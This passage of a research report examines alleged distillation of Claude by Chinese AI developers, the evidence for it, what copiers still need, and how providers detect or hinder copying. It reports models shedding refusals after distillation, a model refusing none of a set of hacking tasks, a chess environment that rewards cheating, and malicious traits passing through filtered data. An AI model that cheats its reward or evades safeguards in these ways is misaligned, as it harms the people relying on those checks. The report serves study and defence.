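A second test covered 90 mathematics and programming problems. The team gave six open-weight models the first four words of another model's reasoning, removed those words from the results, and trained a simple program to tell the models' writing apart. A score of 1.0 means the program always succeeds, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, used their own openings, the program scored 0.99 at telling each of them from Opus. With Opus's openings, the scores fell to 0.97 for Kimi K3 and 0.94 for GLM-5.2, so the program could still tell them from Opus nearly every time.

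The team found a more striking similarity when it compared the 40 most characteristic words and phrases of each model. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 wrote their own openings, neither shared any of these with Opus. Given four words from Opus to start with, Kimi K3 shared 12 and GLM-5.2 shared 15, including variations on "hmm let me reconsider". Four words from the model's own earlier reasoning had no such effect. Kimi K3 also shared 12 phrases with GPT-5.6 Sol without being given any opening words.

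Both models' reasoning also became shorter when it began with an opening from Opus, whose reasoning is much shorter than theirs. Kimi K3's median fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500, and GLM-5.2's from 17,600 to 7,800. But opening with four words from Kimi K2.5 also shortened their reasoning, to 3,500 and 10,100 tokens respectively, and made them use a few of Opus's phrases. Part of the effect therefore comes from starting with another model's words, even when that model isn't Opus.

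The team found no sign that the models had memorised Claude's reasoning. Kimi K3 would need around 10 billion attempts to reproduce a stretch of 16 tokens from it. It would need about 400,000 attempts to reproduce Opus's visible answers when starting with the first 1% of Opus's reasoning. Inkling and a smaller DeepSeek model would need more than 100 trillion.

Panfilov and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish distillation. They had few problems, could not be sure that the recovered traces were exact, and did not control how the hosting companies ran the models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could also have picked up Claude's phrases in other ways. Developers post conversations with Claude online, where anyone collecting data will find them, and a company may train on an open-weight model that had learned from Claude.

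Inkling offers a useful check on the method, although the team included it only for comparison. Thinking Machines says it trained Inkling on Kimi K2.5's outputs, so the second test should have detected a connection, but it didn't. Inkling's reasoning scored at least 0.98 against Kimi K2.5's, even when it began with Kimi K2.5's words. Thinking Machines used this data only to start post-training, and later training may have changed the style. Still, the test can evidently miss cases where one model was trained on another's outputs. The lack of a shift in DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore does not clear DeepSeek, particularly since DeepSeek-V3.1 is older than Opus 4.8.

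The shift in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 is modest evidence that they learned from Claude, directly or indirectly. It carries more weight because their makers are two of the companies that Anthropic accuses on separate grounds. This evidence and the descriptions of Claude cleaning and sorting training data together make it likely that some Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs, though the case against any single model is weaker.

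### Do the answers explain how good the rival models are?

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of what distillation could have contributed. Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning had a median length of 1,100 tokens in Panfilov and colleagues' second test. Allowing for the visible answer as well, suppose that each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text. Anthropic's counts then convert as follows:

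| Company | Period | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.8 billion |
| Alibaba | April 22–June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | 58 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion |
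| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 24 billion |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added together. The token figures could easily be several times too high or too low because exchanges vary in length. When Claude works as an agent, a single exchange may be one short command, while a hard problem can take tens of thousands of tokens. At 500 to 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's larger total would be between 76 and 755 billion tokens.

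These amounts are small compared with the text used to train a base model. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, an earlier generation of its models. Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would be less than 1% of Qwen3's total. Claude's answers can't have replaced the first and largest round of training. The Chinese companies had to do that round themselves or start from someone else's base model.

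The same amounts are large compared with what post-training needs. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to turn ordinary open-weight models into strong reasoning models, and the s1 team got a large gain from 1,000. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Even if Alibaba threw away 99 of every 100, it would still have about 1.5 million. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February report are only about a fifth of its 800,000 examples, but they are still enough to improve a model if the company chose them well.

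Not every exchange produced a training example. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's requests came from customers waiting for an answer, and most of Zhipu's were for cleaning traces it already had. Other requests were for grading answers, which may produce only a score. But grading and cleaning also improve a model's training, so counting only copied answers would understate Claude's contribution.

So the companies had enough material to make a real difference to their models' reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic says its own experiments with distillation brought significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the gains were or whether a company with a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning would gain as much.

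The American agencies go much further, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. They cite the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the answers a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the answers helped. Anthropic claimed more narrowly in February that rapid Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published a measurement that separates the contribution of distillation from the companies' own work.

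The evidence suggests that the original R1 did not get its reasoning ability from OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek's published experiments, reinforcement learning alone brought its base model almost to R1's level in contest mathematics. OpenAI's reasoning models hid their raw traces from the start, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them from the API. It might have used outputs from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but those models were much weaker than R1 at contest mathematics.

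The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said at publication that the figure covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research or experiments. It is therefore a poor estimate of what the model cost to develop, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

The timing of China's progress doesn't fit the strongest claims either. SCSP tracked the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or near the start of the period when the agencies say the campaigns took place. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, during a year when the agencies say several companies were distilling American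 models.

This is only rough evidence. SCSP read the numbers off a chart, and a single new model can move the gap by several points. The gap might have grown even more without distillation, and earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

To measure directly how much Claude's answers contributed, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with them and once without, and compare the results. Alibaba could do this with Qwen, or Moonshot with Kimi, but neither has a reason to publish the result. An American developer could run a similar experiment using an open-weight Chinese base model and answers from the developer's own model, but it would have to guess which answers the Chinese companies kept and how they used them.

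## What must a copier still supply?

A closed model's answers can teach a student model how to solve problems, but the copier still needs a strong base model, chips to train and run it on, tasks for it to practise, and the software that turns a model into a product. Open-weight models provide the base for free. Chips are harder to get, especially for Chinese companies since American export rules tightened in November 2026. The closed model's answers also cover only what the copier asked about, and training on them often weakens the student model's safeguards.

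### A free base model

The imitation models of 2023 fell short of ChatGPT largely because they were built on LLaMA, which was much weaker. Copiers now have many more base models to choose from, including Kimi K3, which is about 200 times the size of the largest LLaMA model used for those imitations.

Starting from a finished base model saves most of the computing. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in its first round. If the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens. Training V3 on them once would take about 1/3,700 of the first round's computation.

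Competitors can download the same base model, though, so it gives nobody an advantage. A start-up that builds on it has to stand out through copied answers, its own training or a better product.

### Chips, practice tasks and software

Running a large model is expensive even if the weights are free. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each, which fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Renting one B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the server would cost about $58 an hour, or $500,000 a year. A small company could afford that, but one server can handle only a limited number of conversations at once, and a chatbot with millions of users needs many servers.

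For reinforcement learning, the copier also needs environments, which are tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly while a program checks the results. An environment for a coding agent might contain a software project with a known bug, the tools to edit and run it, and tests that pass only once the bug is gone. A student can imitate a teacher's transcript, which shows one way to do the task, but it can't attempt the task itself because the transcript doesn't include a working copy of the project or the tests.

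A copier can ask the teacher to write new tasks, but someone still has to make sure that a model can't pass the tests without doing the tasks. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses a chess environment in which a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Rewarding wins in that environment would teach a model to cheat.

The copier also has to build the software that runs the model's tools, stores its notes during long jobs and selects what goes into each prompt. Copied transcripts contain tool commands written for the teacher's software, so the copier must imitate that software or convert the commands to suit its own.

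### How much a teacher helps

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how much a teacher helps a student that learns to predict web text from scratch. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and let the students see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They scored the models by average loss per token, where lower is better. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 10%.

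For ordinary training without a teacher, a model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ tokens reaches a loss of about

$$L = 1.22 + \left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}$$

For a student with $N_S$ parameters that reads $D_S$ tokens, the formula is

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{2243}{N_S^{0.321}} + \frac{24181}{D_S^{0.637}}\right)^{0.764}, \qquad g = \frac{\big(1+(r/1.315)^{11.1}\big)^{-47}}{L_T^{2.549}}$$

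Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, and $r$ is that loss divided by the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The team fitted the formula's constants to 697 results. Everything after $L_T$ is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens but grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on $L_T$.

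Take a student with 1 billion parameters and two possible teachers. One has 7 billion parameters and has read 140 billion tokens, which gives it a loss of 2.02. The other has 70 billion parameters, has read 1.4 trillion tokens and has a loss of 1.74. The formulas give these losses for the student:

| How the student learns | 20 billion tokens | 512 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
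| Ordinary training | 2.37 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| From the 7-billion-parameter teacher | 2.28 | 2.15 | 2.11 |
| From the 70-billion-parameter teacher | 2.25 | 2.19 | 2.16 |

At 20 billion tokens, the smaller teacher lowers the student's loss from 2.37 to 2.28. Ordinary training would need about 56 billion tokens, nearly three times as many, to reach the same loss. The advantage is almost gone by 512 billion tokens, and at 10 trillion the student does slightly better without a teacher. The 10-trillion-token column and the larger teacher go well beyond anything the team tested, so these figures are only a rough guide.

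The larger teacher helps a little at 20 billion tokens but produces a worse student at 512 billion. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best size for a teacher follows from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's loss matters, not its size, and that the gap depends on both the student's size and how well it can learn.

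"Distillation Scaling Laws" concluded that distillation beats ordinary training under two conditions. The student's training budget must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have other uses. A company that would train a teacher only to produce one student would do better to train the student directly. Someone copying a competitor's model meets the second condition because the competitor has already paid to train the teacher.

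But a copier of a closed model rarely gets full probabilities, and it usually distills reasoning into an already trained base model instead of teaching a new one to predict web text. The capacity gap may matter less in that case. For example, the 32-billion-parameter s1 model improved when its makers switched to a stronger teacher.

### Knowledge the copier has to ask for

Newer models need fewer parameters to reason equally well, but about as many to recall obscure facts. Li cites work in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on common tests. But across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, scores for recalling obscure facts rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month at a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A model trained to copy a much larger one therefore can't store all the facts the larger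 model can recall.

Getting the facts out is also difficult. A model can't list everything it knows, so the copier has to ask about each museum or minor scientist separately, and first has to know that they exist. When Li had GPT-5 write factual questions, about 82% landed in the two easiest of seven tiers of obscurity, regardless of the tier Li requested. For the harder tiers, Li had to take names from public databases. But a copier who has such a database often has the answers too, and can give its chatbot a search tool instead of storing the facts in the weights.

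### Safeguards

AI companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and distillation can weaken this training even if all the data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small open-weight models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same family into each one, using 15,000 everyday instructions. They trained some versions on plain text and others on text with the markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, as in a real chat.

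The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, on the test where its refusals weakened most:

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Ordinary fine-tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

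On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, no distilled model got worse by more than 6 points. For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions weakened safety about as much as distillation did. The loss of safety therefore seems to come largely from further training of any kind, and a copier would have to repeat the safety training afterwards.

Other measurements are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models. The distilled models produced stereotypes in response to 10.5% of harmless prompts, against 4.9% for the chat models. They also tried to answer 92% of questions about events after their training data ended. But they were better at protecting private information, leaking it 50% of the time in one type of attack, compared with 97% for the chat models.

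*DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers from being offensive. The paper suggests that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task but lose unstated limits on behaviour. That is plausible, because a limit shows up in a transcript only if somebody tests it, and a copier who collects answers about mathematics and code will see few refusals. Any filters that a provider runs outside the model aren't in its weights, so a student can learn them only by imitating what they let through.

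Tests of the accused companies' models have found weak safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack into systems. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, refused none of the British institute's hacking tasks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. These results don't show that distillation caused the weakness, because Zhipu and Moonshot may have chosen to do less safety training.

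### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Sometimes a student picks up traits that the copier never asked about. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and then had it write only lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. In the version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

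Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The team trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it write out solutions to school mathematics problems and removed any that were wrong or looked malicious. A student model trained on the rest still gave malicious answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

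The effect depends on a shared starting point, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and that training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta_T$, and

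$$\Delta_T \cdot \left(J^\top J\Delta_T\right) = \lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. A model with different starting weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee does not hold.

Experiments mostly suggest that traits transfer only between models with the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share theirs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen, two open-weight families. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) detected a weak effect between Qwen and Llama. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Llama model named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none,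 while a second Qwen model did so in 57% to 80%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found weak transfer between unrelated small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

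A model can also learn a skill from another model's answers on unrelated topics. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases. They then trained a student model, built from the same base model, on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, after removing everything about letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student learned a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, only when it was given the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. With text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the right numbers.

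A company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers should therefore get little beyond what the text contains. It could get more if the provider built its closed model on a public base that the copier can also download. Ordinary prose may also transfer more between unrelated models than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose, even after the researchers filtered out direct references.

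### Can a copier overtake its teacher?

Imitation training rewards a student model for matching its teacher, so even a perfect imitator would only be as good as the teacher. Collecting answers and training on them also takes time, and the provider may release a better model in the meantime, so a company that only imitated would always be behind.

But a copier can train a student on better work than the teacher's average. If the teacher solves a set of problems 60% of the time, the copier can check the answers with a program and train only on the correct ones. The student can then improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which are scored on correctness rather than resemblance to the teacher's answers. A copier can also combine teachers, taking mathematics from one and programming from another. Even without these methods, some of the student models that Busbridge and colleagues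 trained predicted text better than their teachers did.

Kimi K3 may be an example of a student model that overtook its teacher. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, but if it trained K3 on the Claude answers it allegedly relayed, which came mostly from Opus, then K3 beat its main Claude teacher on most of them.

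The British hacking tests have the advantage that Moonshot didn't run them. Martin reported that K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks, at about $42 per successful attack. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests, so Moonshot probably couldn't have collected many hacking examples from it. K3.1 Pro's skill more likely came from general programming ability and Moonshot's own training, though answers from other models may have contributed to both.

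Matching or beating particular models is different from taking the lead. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023.

### The gap in late 2026

That finding is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that SCSP used to track the gap between the two countries. On this index, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158, according to SCSP. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, as Epoch AI calculated, so 5 points is about four months of progress. Other comparisons give between four and eight months:

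| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, which had similar overall ability | 6 months between releases |

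Converting points to months is imprecise. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would be nearly seven months, not four. The real gap may also be larger. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests.

Limited access to chips may now widen the gap. Chinese companies have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by using data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for large amounts of this computing power. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report published by The Business Times, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. At the recent rate of progress, the best models would gain another 7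 points in those extra six months.

This worst-case forecast comes from unnamed sources, and companies can partly make up for missing chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in November, is based on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and the company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. Distillation also saves computing. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip restrictions, because developers can draw on abilities that American companies have already paid to create.

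The size of the gap doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copying. A company that copied each new American model would lag by a few months, because it would have to wait for the release, collect answers and train on them. A company that worked independently, with fewer chips and ideas from published research, might lag by just as much. The tests also concentrate on mathematics, science and programming, where distillation and reinforcement learning both work well, so high scores could come from either method.

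A sudden loss of access to American models would be more informative if nothing else changed. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources said that American companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation had contributed to the delay, which suggests that Zhipu relied to some extent on American models' answers. But the same source said that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes Chinese developers losing chips and access to American models at the same time. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which loss was responsible.

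## Can providers detect or prevent copying?

Providers can make copying slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown how to prevent it while selling useful answers. Anthropic says its latest measures cut the data that copiers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. In the broadest academic comparison, most defences barely affected the copies, although the experiments were far smaller than the campaigns that American companies describe.

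A clear, correct solution to a programming problem helps the customer who asked for it, but it is also a good training example for a copier's model. The provider can't stop copiers from using such answers without knowing who is asking, and it can rarely tell this from the request itself. In February 2026 Anthropic published an example of the prompts that copiers send, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest analysts might ask for the same thing. The copiers gave themselves away by sending variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

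Providers can look for such patterns in incoming requests. They can also alter their answers so that a student model learns little from them, or mark the answers so that a student trained on them is recognisable. After a rival releases a model, providers can test it for signs that it was derived from their own.

### Six ways of copying, compared

Liu and colleagues tested all four kinds of defence in their October 2026 benchmark. They first compared six ways of copying, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the original and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. To test the defences, they mostly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 7B. These are open-weight models, but the simulated copier saw only the text the original produced. Most experiments used 1,000 queries. About 80% of the question pool came from real chatbot users, and the rest came from public collections on mathematics, science, general knowledge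 and common sense.

Three of the methods train the student only on the original's output. Plain imitation uses complete answers. Model Leeching puts each question into a template and keeps only the text of the answer. QEDKS turns three starting questions into about a thousand. The other three also use the student's own output. SODA trains the student to prefer the original's answers to its own, LoRD repeatedly compares pairs of answers, and GAD trains the student against a discriminator.

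The table gives the average accuracy over six tests, in percent. The similarity score measures how close the student's answers are in meaning to the original's. It is 1 for identical answers and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Similarity at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 | 61.0 | 56.3 | 0.073 |
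| QEDKS | 59.9 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 0.349 |
| SODA | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 0.338 |
| LoRD | – | 57.4 | – | 0.289 |
| GAD | – | 55.8 | – | 0.148 |

Model Leeching nearly matched the best accuracy at 1,000 queries, but its copy's answers were the least like the original model's because the copy had trained on answers alone.

The accuracy scores hardly depend on the number of queries. With 100 times as many answers, plain imitation's score changed by less than a point, and two other methods got worse. At 10,000 queries, 46% of the plain imitator's four-word sequences were repeats, up from 12%. Liu and colleagues did not tune the training separately for each budget, which may explain the decline. They also give no scores for the student before training, so it may have learned very little from the original. This limits what the benchmark can show about defences, which can only be tested if the student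 learns something without them.

### Spotting suspicious requests

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judge requests in large batches. Their program turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the requests are to one another. It compares a new batch with a batch of past requests from honest users:

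$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{new}} + \bar{k}_{\text{honest}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the third is the average similarity between requests from different batches. If the new batch also comes from honest users, all three averages might be 0.3, giving a score of zero. If the new requests are unusually similar to each other (averaging 0.5) and less similar to the honest ones (averaging 0.25), the score rises to 0.3.

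The program sets its alarm level by comparing many pairs of honest batches and taking the score that only 5% of the pairs exceed, so it needs no examples of copying. The team tested it on 14 combinations of copiers' and honest users' requests, in batches of 1,500. The program flagged every batch that came entirely from a copier and only 0.3% of honest batches. PRADA, an older detector, caught 78% of the copiers' batches and falsely flagged 7% of honest ones.

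Real traffic mixes copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and passed on both kinds. The new detector still caught every batch in which a quarter of the requests came from a copier, 94% of batches when the share was a tenth, and 59% when it was a twentieth.

In the October benchmark, the same detector, listed as MMD, either caught everything or nothing:

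| Detector | Plain imitation: batches flagged | QEDKS: batches flagged | Honest users: batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

QEDKS builds its requests from three starting questions, so they are unusually alike. The plain imitator's questions came mostly from real chatbot conversations, so they looked like ordinary traffic. The June test was easier in this respect, because the copiers' and honest users' requests often came from different kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews. The benchmark's batches were also much smaller, at 50 requests each, which gives a detector less evidence. The false alarm rates are rough because the team had only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% represents a single batch.

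### Answers that teach badly

There are often several equally good ways to word an answer, and some of them teach a student less than others. Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this freedom. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student and estimates, for each possible next token $i$, how much training on it would harm the stand-in. If $\ell$ is the stand-in's loss on a set of test questions and $q_i$ is the probability it gives to the token, the estimated harm is

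$$\Delta_i = \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \ln q_i$$

Here $\nabla$ is the direction of weight change that increases a quantity fastest. Training on token $i$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \ln q_i$. If this also raises the loss, $\Delta_i$ is positive. The provider picks tokens with probability proportional to $p_i\,e^{\lambda\Delta_i}$, where $p_i$ is the model's normal probability and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $\Delta_i$ affects the choice.

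Suppose the next word could be "so" (60% probability, $\Delta = -2$) or "thus" (40%, $\Delta = 3$). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting in the benchmark, the probabilities become about 48% and 52%. A reader would hardly notice, but the student learns from slightly worse examples at every step. A larger $\lambda$ would harm the student more, but it would also push the model towards unlikely words, which could make the answer worse for everyone.

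DOGe pursues the same goal by retraining the model's last layer. In trace rewriting, a model rewrites the whole answer before the customer sees it. These are the students' average accuracies, in percent, after 1,000 queries:

| Copying method | Normal answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
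| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The largest effect was 3.5 points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with the altered answers. Trace rewriting was the only method that lowered all three scores, each by less than a point. Chance could explain differences this small. Liu and colleagues measured only the students, so their results don't show whether honest customers would have received worse answers.

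A provider could instead waste the copier's queries. For each of several fields, Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, built a network of 1,500 correct but useless facts, such as facts about long-abandoned medical theories. When a user seems to be copying the model, the software adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each answer. A program that picks its next question from the previous answer then asks about that topic, and each useless answer leads to three more. In tests where GPT-4.1 was the model being copied, this reduced the copies' agreement with it by 6.2% on average.

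Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users, but their rule for flagging suspicious users is broad. It adds to a user's suspicion score for requests of eight or more tokens, for words like "explain" and "define", and for continued use. With their settings, any sufficiently long session of ordinary-length questions would cross the threshold. A medical student revising for an exam could therefore start getting pointers to obsolete theories.

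### Marks that a student inherits

A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common type, a secret key and the few tokens before each position select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the software adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. If they would normally have a combined probability of 25%, they now have

$$\frac{0.25\,e^2}{0.25\,e^2 + 0.75} \approx 71\%$$

A watermark makes a model favor certain tokens, though the effect is smaller where only one word fits. A student model trained on watermarked text may pick up a faint preference for the same tokens. Researchers call this radioactivity because the training data leaves a trace in the student.

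To test a suspect model, the provider collects $n$ tokens of its text and uses the key to count the selected tokens, $g$. Without any influence from the watermark, about a quarter should be selected, and the provider calculates how far the count is from that:

$$z = \frac{g - 0.25\,n}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times n}}$$

If 2,650 of 10,000 tokens are selected instead of the expected 2,500, $z$ is about 3.5. An unmarked model would score that high by chance about once in 3,700 tests. This probability is the p-value, and a small one counts as evidence of copying.

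The benchmark applied the test to students trained on marked answers and to otherwise identical students trained on unmarked ones:

| Copying method | p-value, trained on unmarked answers | p-value, trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The watermark test did not detect the plain imitator or the SODA student. For the QEDKS student, it gave a p-value of about 1 in 38 million, which would normally be very strong evidence of copying marked text, but the result was practically the same for a student trained without marked answers. A likely cause is that the formula treats every token as independent. A student that repeats stock phrases also repeats the selected tokens in them, so the share of selected tokens can be far from a quarter for reasons unrelated to the watermark. A company that relied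 on this p-value alone could accuse an innocent competitor.

The other two marks did no better. GINSEW adds a repeating pattern to the model's probabilities, but its signal in the students was practically zero. Antidistillation fingerprinting, which is designed for students to inherit, also gave no meaningful signal.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether rewording marked answers before training would remove the marks. It wasn't a fair test, since there was hardly any signal to remove, but rewording did reduce the student's accuracy. Paraphrasing by another model lowered it by 0.1 to 3.6 points, depending on the mark, and machine translation into French and back lowered it by 5 to 11 points.

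### Testing a finished model for descent

DuFFin, the tenth defence in the benchmark, works without marks. It measures how often the suspect model and the original give the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions. A copy should agree with the original more often than an unrelated model does.

The three students agreed with the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four comparison models agreed on between 28% and 71%. In the 12 possible pairings of a student with a comparison model, the student had the higher score in only two, fewer than the six expected by chance.

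The comparison was harsh because three of the four models belong to the same Qwen family as the original. The one that agreed on 71% was Alibaba's own smaller chat model, which probably had similar training. But two of the students also scored below the only model from another company, Mistral 7B, which agreed on 36%. Copying the original's answers to everyday questions evidently did not make them choose the same options on an academic test. Methods that look for shared mistakes or habits of phrasing may work better, but so far they too have produced only suggestive evidence.

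### From thousands of queries to millions

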